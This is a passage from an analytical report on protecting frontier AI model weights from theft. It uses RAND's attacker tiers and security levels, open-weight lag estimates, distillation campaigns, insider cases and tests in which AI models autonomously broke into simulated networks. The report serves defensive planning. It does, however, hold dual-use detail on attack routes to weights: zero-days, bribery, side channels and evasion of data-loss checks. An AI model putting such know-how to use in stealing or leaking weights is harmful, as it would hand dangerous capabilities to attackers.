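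These reasons apply only to deliberate publication. A state that stole the weights could still have them stolen from it, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

A state might also share stolen weights with domestic companies without meaning to arm anyone. Many of China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights. If a government gave such a company a stolen model, the company could train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish the result. Beginners everywhere would then get much of the stolen model's capability, even though the stolen weights themselves were never published. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

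Other thieves are less likely to keep the weights to themselves. A criminal syndicate that steals them for money has to sell them or threaten to publish them, and someone who steals them because they believe AI should be free will publish them at once. Under the rule that a doubtful answer counts as a yes, these attackers and states all belong on the list of attackers for a claim about novices, as long as the stolen copy offers something people can't otherwise download.

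### When the window opens and closes

The exposure window is the period during which stolen weights would give the thief, or anyone who later receives them, a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. It opens when the developer first stores weights that have the capability, which can be months before release. It closes when anyone can download a model with an equivalent capability. A rival's guarded service doesn't close it, because the rival's safeguards still restrict use of the capability. RAND notes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

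How long the weights must stay secret depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

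In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag between leading open-weight models and closed models in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

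All of these estimates measure the time between two releases. A developer that tests a finished model for three months before releasing it has to add those three months, so a four-month lag means the weights must stay secret for seven months.

### Why the average may mislead

An average over many benchmarks can misstate the gap for a single dangerous capability, and the benchmarks themselves may overstate how well open models perform. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers may run open models through hosting companies that degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. Converting scores into months is also imprecise. Epoch AI's average gap of eight index points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI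 released more than eight months apart.

The lag also differs between closely related skills. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of building working attacks from flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The period in which the weights must stay secret may therefore already have ended for a claim about finding flaws, but it had not ended for a claim about exploiting them as well as Mythos 5 does.

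Open models also don't catch up at a steady pace. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI placed Moonshot's newest model significantly below the most recent closed ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Then, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests it built complete attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind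 on its own. So an open model reached that capability about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it has little obvious reason to invent a result that makes its own model look less exceptional.

There is little evidence for biology. AISI says its results can't be extended to other capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the organisation's estimates, covers general ability, hacking and visual reasoning but not help with weapons. If the companies that publish weights remove dangerous biology from their training data, closed weights might need to stay secret for years, though a single release by a company that doesn't could end that need at once.

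### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Companies legitimately distill their own models. A competitor can distill someone else's model without access to the weights by sending huge numbers of requests through ordinary accounts. Google reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, but it did see distillation attacks on its own models.

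In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cyber defence agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly route requests through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide the country of origin, and spread them over many paid accounts to stay under usage limits. The agencies write that such campaigns "form the core" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

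The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. GLM-5.3 came out that August. The timing suggests that distillation helped Z.ai catch up, but it doesn't show how many months this saved, and Z.ai might have closed much of the gap anyway. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. If distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real use, distillation shortens the lag measured on benchmarks by more than the real lag.

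Distillation can copy only what the service will produce. If the developer's filters block answers about pathogens, a competitor can't collect them. It can still copy the general reasoning and planning skills that make a model a good tutor, and get the biology from elsewhere. The developer's account checks therefore affect the length of the window as well as misuse of the service. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, watching for accounts that run day and night, and giving suspected copiers varied or weaker answers.

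Distillation shortens the time the weights must stay secret, which makes the developer's premise about theft easier to defend. But it does this only by letting the capability spread another way, so the world is no safer. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and distillation reduces that time.

### Four months against 24 months

Take the claim that a model can coach beginners through making a known pathogen, and suppose any theft might lead to publication, so every attacker matters. One developer expects a free equivalent within 4 months, and another expects it to take 24. If each attacker starts on the day the window opens, RAND's durations give the following.

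| Tier | Time for the operation | Window of 4 months | Window of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Several days | Fits | Fits |
| OC2 | Several weeks | Fits | Fits |
| OC3 | Several months | Three months fits with one to spare; five months is too long | Fits, with more than a year left |
| OC4 | A year | Ends eight months too late | Fits, with a year left |
| OC5 | Years | Ends far too late | Two years ends just as the window closes; anything longer is too late |

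A developer with a short window still needs to defend against states, even though the table read literally implies otherwise, because states don't wait for a particular model to exist before they attack the company that will build it. If an operation takes $L$ months and began $H$ months before the window opened, it succeeds in time whenever $L - H$ is less than the length of the window. A year-long operation therefore finishes within a four-month window if it had a head start of more than eight months. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years, so a state that broke in to steal the previous model may still be inside when the next one finishes training. The table's durations also describe an effort, and a lucky operation can end early. A short window most plausibly shuts out a gang that starts from nothing after reading about the model in the news, and then only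 if the gang works slowly.

A short window still reduces the risk from a state, because the state has less time to succeed. The earlier calculation allowed a 0.5% chance of theft over the whole period. If that chance is spread evenly over time, it allows about 1.5% a year for a 4-month window but only 0.25% a year for a 24-month window.

A shorter window also leaves less time for the weights to spread. A leak as fast as LLaMA's would fall within either a four-month or a 24-month window, while one that took three years, as the NSA's may have done, would fall outside both. Beginners who received the weights in the third month of a four-month window would be only one month ahead of anyone who waited for the free equivalent. That is a small gain for a project in which the laboratory work alone takes months. With a 24-month window, the same group could have the capability for nearly two years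 before it became free.

Hacking takes far less time. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. If a model has new hacking abilities, a month alone with its stolen weights is plenty of time for an attacker to use them.

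A developer can't know how long its weights must stay secret until that period ends, and strong security takes longer to build than an open-weight lab takes to release its next model. A developer that plans for 24 months when it needs only 4 overspends on security, but one that plans for 4 months when it needs 24 may lose the weights with most of the danger still ahead. It is safer to plan for the long end of the range, and to assume the weights still need protection until tests of the dangerous task itself show that a downloadable model performs it equally well.

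## Translating an attacker class into a security level

A developer that knows which attackers its argument must exclude, and for how long, still has to choose a level of security. On RAND's scale this can look like simple matching. For each attacker, the developer describes the operation it would probably mount (its people, time, money and prior access) and finds the lowest tier that covers it. The highest of these tiers gives the level. A well-funded terrorist organisation falls in OC3, which calls for SL3, and an intelligence service that would treat the theft as routine work falls in OC4, which calls for SL4.

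Each security level has the same number as an attacker tier because RAND defined the levels that way. Judging whether a particular set of defences stops a particular tier is much harder, and RAND relied on a table of expert estimates to do it. A safety case that cites a security level based on RAND's benchmarks depends on that table.

### How RAND scored 38 ways of stealing weights

The table in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) is based on the same 32 interviews as the rest of RAND's scale. Fourteen of the interviewees were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

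The team first listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. They included a few others because several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

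The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the results in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a group couldn't carry out an attack it had already carried out.

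A score of 1 means that one operation against one target has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the protections that any company can easily get, roughly RAND's SL1 benchmark. If an attack vector consists of defeating one specific defence, RAND assumed that the company had that defence.

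An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The estimate also accounts for willingness, so an organisation that could stage an armed raid but would not accept the risk gets a low score for armed raids.

### From scores to levels

RAND places a defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it counters, where "feasibly" means a score above 1. If amateurs score 1 on some vector and lone professionals score 2, the defence against it belongs in SL2. Applying the rule to the whole table gives the following counts.

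| Tier | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors that first score above 1 at this tier | Vectors scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 14 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 8 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 1 | 29 |

RAND counts eight attack vectors open only to states in its text and "about a dozen" in one figure, but its table shows nine. Eight of those nine first score above 1 at OC4, and the ninth, a military takeover of the site, does so only at OC5.

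More new attack vectors appear at OC3 than at any other level. A developer moving from SL2 to SL3 must defend against 14 more kinds of attack, and one moving from SL3 to SL4 must defend against eight more. Stronger attackers are also better at the attacks that weaker ones can carry out. An OC3 operation has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with 13 of the vectors, and an OC5 operation has that chance with 29.

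### Where the step from SL3 to SL4 comes from

Six rows of the table show both effects. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A side-channel attack infers secrets from physical traces of a machine's work, such as electromagnetic emissions.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
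| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Anyone can exploit flaws with a known fix, so updating software promptly belongs in SL1, and updates become more frequent at each level up to SL3. Individual zero-days first score above 1 at OC2. A crime syndicate will probably find one, with a score of 4, but RAND's experts thought it much less likely to have a large stock of them. A leading state probably has such a stock, so it can use another when one fails.

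Under the strict rule, defences against zero-days at scale start at SL3, because OC3 already scores 2 for that attack. The defences step up at SL4 because the score rises to 4. Nevo and colleagues cite access to large numbers of zero-days as one reason SL4 has four independent layers of security, while SL3 has two.

Wiretaps have the same scores, but the reason is that a state can intercept communications networks, not that it has better hackers. RAND's final lists depart slightly from its rule here. They include encryption of weights in transit at SL2, but protection of the storage system itself against eavesdropping only at SL4. The experts adjusted the lists after the rule was applied, so a developer can't reconstruct a benchmark from the scores alone.

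Physical evasion and side-channel attacks are two of the eight vectors that become feasible at OC4, so the SL4 benchmark bans devices near the weights and adds shielding against the simplest attacks that exploit emissions. Based on RAND's scores, a company that needs to exclude only OC3 attackers can leave out these measures.

A rise in score from 2 to 4 calls for extra layers. Suppose an attacker's chance of defeating any one layer is the middle of the band, 30% for a score of 2 and 70% for a score of 4, and that layers fail independently. The attacker with a 30% chance gets through two layers 9% of the time. The attacker with a 70% chance gets through two layers 49% of the time, four layers 24% of the time, and eight layers, the number in RAND's SL5 benchmark, 6% of the time. Under these assumptions, four layers protect less well against a state than two do against a gang. Real layers are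 seldom independent, because one stolen administrator's account may open several of them.

### Three ways to misread the table

A score describes the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, not the chance that the attacker steals the weights. Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, scores 3 for amateurs, so an amateur has an even chance of tricking someone at an ordinary company in a way that helps the attack. A theft that takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has a 34% chance overall, and each step should be harder against a company with better defences than SL1.

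The score doesn't set an upper limit on the chance of theft either. Attackers can try more than one route, and two independent routes with a 34% chance each give a 56% chance that at least one works. RAND also assumes that attackers, particularly states, have other vectors that security experts don't know about.

A score of 1 also covers any chance of success up to 20%. The rule treats such an attack as infeasible, so the scores alone give no reason to include defences in SL3 against the nine vectors on which OC3 scores 1. For some of the nine, such as military takeover, the true chance must be close to zero. But the earlier calculation allowed only a 0.5% chance of theft over the whole period, a fortieth of that 20%. A developer that relies on SL3 should therefore explain why each of the nine vectors is negligible for the attackers on its list.

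The tiers describe operations, so it is also a mistake to read them as kinds of actor. No security level corresponds to "We defend against criminals, not states." A company at SL3 should stop many of a state's low-priority attempts, but it has no assurance against a syndicate willing to spend $10 million.

The OC3 column is also a composite. RAND scored each vector for whichever OC3 attacker is best at it, so one score may reflect a hacking gang and another a disgruntled employee. No single OC3 attacker is likely to have every ability in the column, so it probably overstates the threat from any one of them. For a safety case, that is safer than understating it.

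The third mistake, ignoring repeated attempts, does more damage to the numbers than the others.

### Repeated attempts

If one operation succeeds with probability $p$, and $n$ operations are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack with a 5% chance of success has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The table gives other cases.

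| Chance per operation | 3 operations | 10 operations | 30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

RAND estimates more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each leading state, and cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. States spread these operations over many targets, but only a few companies train frontier models, so nobody outside the agencies knows how many would be aimed at one developer. Ten over the life of a model, from all states together, is a plausible guess.

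RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart most" OC4 operations. If that means stopping 95% of them, at least one of ten independent operations would succeed about 40% of the time. To keep the total risk under the 0.5% from the earlier arithmetic, each operation's chance of success would have to be less than about one in 2,000, a far stricter standard than RAND's definition sets.

The independence assumption can make the total too high or too low. Suppose the 5% mostly reflects the chance that the company has one serious vulnerability that any competent team would find. Then ten attempts add little to the first, and the total stays near 5%. The company can also close a route after noticing a failed attempt. On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures, and an intruder who doesn't reach the weights may keep a foothold for the next attempt. A developer that claims a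 lower total than the formula gives should explain why, for example by citing a record of past intrusions that its staff caught early.

The premise about theft therefore needs a number of expected operations as well as a tier. "The system is at SL4" doesn't supply one.

### The experts' split over SL4 and SL5

A score of 2 in the table could mean that every expert thought 2, or that some thought 1 and others thought 4. Under the rule, that difference can move a defence from one level to the next. RAND found fairly little disagreement about ordinary hacking, but a great deal about physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. Experts disagreed particularly about side-channel attacks and zero-days at scale, both of which help to separate SL4 from SL3. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state tiers.

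The disagreement about the benchmarks follows the same pattern. It was small at SL3 but larger at SL4 and SL5, where optimists thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone and pessimists thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The experts split over individual measures too. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some thought limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. The experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones mattered most. They overwhelmingly agreed on the need for modern, well-run security infrastructure and the value of confidential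 computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it.

For a safety case the two camps matter unequally. If the optimists are right, a developer at SL4 has spent more than it needed to, and the argument still holds. If the pessimists are right, the argument fails. Suppose the developer meets the SL4 benchmark in full. It gives three chances in four to the view that the benchmark works roughly as intended, so that an OC4 operation succeeds 5% of the time. It gives one chance in four to the pessimists, on whose view the operation succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance is

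$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 80\% \approx 24\%$$

Nearly all of the total comes from the pessimists. If the developer improved its controls enough to halve the 5%, the total would fall only to 22%. Adding measures from the same list barely helps, because the doubt is about whether the list works at all. It would help far more to get evidence that could settle that doubt, such as the results of a serious theft attempt by people who have run operations for a state.

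An argument that relies on SL5 also has to account for RAND's definition, under which an SL5 system only "could plausibly" thwart OC5 attackers. Reaching SL5 therefore doesn't establish that those attackers are excluded. A developer that has to exclude them needs a further argument, for example that no leading state would give this theft top priority during the exposure window, which would require evidence about states' intentions.

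*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), a first attempt to put numbers on the cyber risks from AI, publishes its estimates even though they are very uncertain, so that experts can pinpoint exactly where they disagree. A safety case could likewise state the weight it gives to each camp. A reviewer who thinks one in four is too much weight for the optimists can then redo the calculation with a different number.

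### What AI has done to the 2024 scores

RAND warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and that some could change substantially. It marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking, and the five specific to AI systems. The zero-day vectors were not among them, but some of the best public evidence of AI progress since then has concerned zero-days.

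AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

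AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that AISI later used to test GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

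AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test from December, on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and models solved it the first time it was used.

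The test's conditions limit what its results show. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no real users, and ran software that was missing recent fixes. Its machines had automated protection, but there was no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that they do not show that a model could evade a capable security team (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine).

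But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might do better with more money, better supporting software or a person steering them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

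OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. The rating's condition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided closely matches RAND's vector "direct access to zero-days at scale". If the rating is right, anyone who has the model without its safeguards has an ability that RAND's experts in 2024 thought only states were likely to have. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its product.

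No public source seems to have re-scored the 2024 table for attackers with 2026 models. The closest is a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers theft of the know-how behind AI models. It reprints the 2024 definitions of tiers and levels unchanged but adds new expert ratings, collected through a process built around a May 2025 workshop. The experts rated attacks through the open-source software that AI developers build on as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 table, the closest attack vector scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2.

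That difference is only weak evidence that the old scores are now too low. The experts were rating the security of know-how, which is harder to protect than weights, and they answered yes or no where the 2024 experts gave a score. They also met before any of the 2026 models existed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is about weights, but it doesn't settle the matter either. It covers 31 "high-feasibility" vectors, close to the 29 that score above 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table, but the two counts may not measure the same thing.

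### An OC3 group with a leading model

A developer writing a safety case now has to adjust the scores by judgement. A sensible way to do this is to check, for each row, whether the attack vector depends mainly on skilled software work, which a model can supply. The last column below is a planning judgement about a crime syndicate that has a leading hacking model without safeguards.

| Vector | OC3 in 2024 | OC4 in 2024 | OC3 with a leading model | Reason |
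|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 | The model does the searching and testing |
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 4 | Close to OpenAI's definition of Critical |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 2 | 3 | 3 | The same skill on a narrower target |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 2 | Depends on access to communications networks |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 1 | Needs trained people on the spot |
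| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 | Analysis gets easier, but someone must still get near the machines |

The syndicate matches a state's scores on software but keeps its old scores on nearly everything else. Of the nine vectors on which OC3 scored 1 in 2024, only model extraction (reconstructing weights from a model's answers) looks like mainly software work. The others need resources such as soldiers, planted employees or influence over the makers of security products.

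Comparing labour gives a similar result. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation amounts to 40 months of one person's work, and an OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, amounts to 1,200. The syndicate would therefore need 30 times its own labour to match an OC4 operation. At the rental price used earlier, its $1 million would pay for 14 servers for four months. If each server runs 20 copies of the model, the syndicate would have 280 copies working day and night. If each copy were as good as an experienced hacker, the syndicate would have more labour than an OC4 operation.

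Zero Energy gives some support to that condition for one kind of task on an undefended network, but none for a long covert operation against people who are looking for intruders. An attacker also can't get decades of accumulated access by spending money on servers.

So the syndicate should count as OC4 for attacks through software and as OC3 for other attacks. The developer takes the SL3 benchmark and adds the SL4 measures that assume software will fail, such as four independent security layers and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. It can leave out most of the measures against spies and physical intrusion, unless it must also defend against a state. This is still a large burden, because RAND expected the SL4 measures to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than those at lower levels.

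RAND defines the tiers by people, time, money and access, so the syndicate is still OC3. But such a group can now do more, so a system needs stronger security to qualify as SL3. A developer can either keep the group in OC3 and strengthen the SL3 benchmark, or move the group to OC4 and leave the benchmarks unchanged. Keeping the group in OC3 and using the 2024 benchmark without strengthening it would understate the security needed. A safety case that cites a level should therefore give the year of the benchmark behind it.

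The adjustment applies only to attackers who have such a model. OpenAI serves its models with safeguards, so a syndicate would need a jailbreak, a stolen copy or an open-weight equivalent. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, an open equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. The lag may be longer after a jump this large, but a developer whose weights must stay secret for a year or more should assume that every OC3 group will have such a model by the end of that period.

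The same reasoning applies one tier down. At $168 a run, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts on a network like Zero Energy, and an amateur's $1,000 would pay for five. States gain too, though more in the number of operations they can run than in skill. If a shortage of skilled staff limits how many OC4 operations a state runs each year, models will raise that number, and we should expect more attempts.

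### Defenders with the same models

The argument for leaving the 2024 scores unchanged is that defenders have these models too. *AI Security Priorities* describes work that could tilt the advantage toward defenders, including using AI to write more secure code and audit systems at scale. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly calls for AI defences that constantly watch for new flaws and fix them before attackers can use them.

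A frontier developer is unusually well placed to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers exploit them. It has its strongest model months before anyone outside can use it, it has source code that an outside attacker lacks, and it can spend far more than a syndicate's $1 million. If the developer has already fixed every flaw the model can find, a syndicate that later gets the same model will find nothing with it. On this view, the two sides' gains from the model cancel out, and the syndicate is still an ordinary OC3 attacker.

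The argument is strong, but it depends on the search being nearly complete. Suppose the developer's systems contain 20 flaws that could each help an intruder reach the weights, and its own search has a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one survives is 64%. If the search has a 99% chance of catching each flaw, the figure is still 18%. To steal the weights, an attacker would still have to find a surviving flaw and get through the other layers, which is another reason for having four layers.

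A developer also runs a lot of software written by other companies. It can report flaws in that software but often can't fix them itself, and attackers may use a flaw in the days before a fix arrives. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, but few large companies manage this for everything they run. Leading states may also have models as good as the developer's, in which case the developer has no head start against the attackers it finds hardest to stop.

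The public tests can't show which side gains more, since Zero Energy had no defenders. A developer should test its own systems by having attackers use the strongest available model against the security team and AI tools that would face a real intrusion. Until it has done so, it should give its AI defences no credit in the safety case and plan for OC4 attacks on its software. If the defence holds, the developer can use that evidence to argue for OC3, and it should repeat the test whenever a much stronger model appears. Better models on either side matter less for the vectors in which someone bribes or threatens an employee, where RAND's experts already gave OC3 attackers a 4 in 2024.

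## Where insiders fit

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the developer's systems, acting alone or for someone else. Most of the defences discussed so far are meant to keep outsiders away from the weights, and an insider is already past many of them. Fixing every software flaw in the network does little to stop an engineer whose job includes loading the weights onto servers.

Nevo and colleagues exclude insiders from the threats SL2 covers, but note that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, because OC3 groups them with crime syndicates based on cost. The measures against the two groups are "partially but not fully overlapping".

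Money spent on defending against insiders also helps protect against outsiders, much more than the reverse. If staff can reach the weights only through software that won't copy them, a gang that steals an employee's password can't copy them either. Prompt software updates and careful checks on suppliers help keep a gang out, but they do little to stop someone with a badge and a password.

### How "SL3" can hide a weakness

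RAND's SL3 benchmark combines measures against outside attackers and insiders, so a company that implements all of it has addressed insiders too. But a company might claim SL3 on narrower evidence. For example, it might hire a skilled team to break in from outside and report SL3 security when the team fails, without also giving the testers employee credentials, as the benchmark calls for.

Suppose also that 300 of its researchers can read the files that hold the weights, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If these chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one researcher steals the weights that year, about fifty times the 0.5% allowed earlier for theft over the whole period. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the failed break-in is no evidence that the real one is lower.

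Stopping below SL3 can also be a mistake, even if amateurs are the only people who could cause harm with the model. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, who are OC1 attackers, from stealing the weights. But an employee who publishes the weights gives them to every amateur, and neither SL1 nor SL2 is meant to stop that employee.

### Four kinds of insider

Insiders have very different resources behind them, so they don't all belong in OC3. RAND's feasibility scores help separate them.

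| Insider | Closest scores in RAND's table, OC1 to OC5 | Tier to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Lone disgruntled employee | No row of its own | OC3 |
| Employee bribed or coerced by criminals | Bribes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5; extortion the same | OC3, with the gang's skills and the employee's access combined |
| Employee recruited or placed by a state | Candidate placement 1, 1, 1, 3, 5; bribes as above | OC4, or OC5 if the theft is a top priority |
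| Contractor or vendor with access | Vendors with access to information 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | OC3 if acting alone, otherwise the tier of whoever is behind them |

RAND had the lone employee in mind when it put insiders in OC3. An employee might publish the weights because of a grievance or a belief that powerful AI should be free to all. Such a person is hard to spot because there is no outside contact or payment to notice. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material out. In only about 40% of them had people noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

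Criminals can reach the same employee with money or threats. The score for bribes rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, and only extortion rises as steeply between neighbouring tiers. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, so the low score for weaker attackers looks doubtful. The definition of OC3 covers a gang without access or an insider without resources. A gang that has bribed an engineer has both access and resources, so the developer should test its defences against a skilled team that starts with an engineer's account.

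A state can also plant someone through candidate placement, which means training people and helping them get hired. RAND scores this 1 for every tier below OC4. An agent's training isn't specific to one company, so a state may already have suitable people when it first takes an interest in a developer. For bribery, RAND scores a state running a standard operation no higher than a crime syndicate.

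RAND also explains why a developer can't reliably tell a state's recruit from other insiders. Recruiters can hide who they are and what they want, so the employee may never learn that a state was involved. A recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or offer someone who fears AI a plan that seems to slow it down. An argument that covers employees who act alone but not those who work for a state therefore relies on a distinction that neither the company nor the employee may be able to make.

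Contractors and vendors vary most in their access. RAND's examples include a 2022 breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. The attackers got in through one of Okta's vendors and gained access to 366 companies. The Miqu upload of 2024, the nearest thing to an insider leak of a leading model, also came from outside the developer, through a customer's employee. Many contractors can use a model but can't reach its weights, so their use of it falls under the service's safeguards rather than weight security.

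### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied them into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The files described the chips, systems and software that Google uses in its AI supercomputers. Google first questioned him in December 2023, seven months after the uploads ended. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

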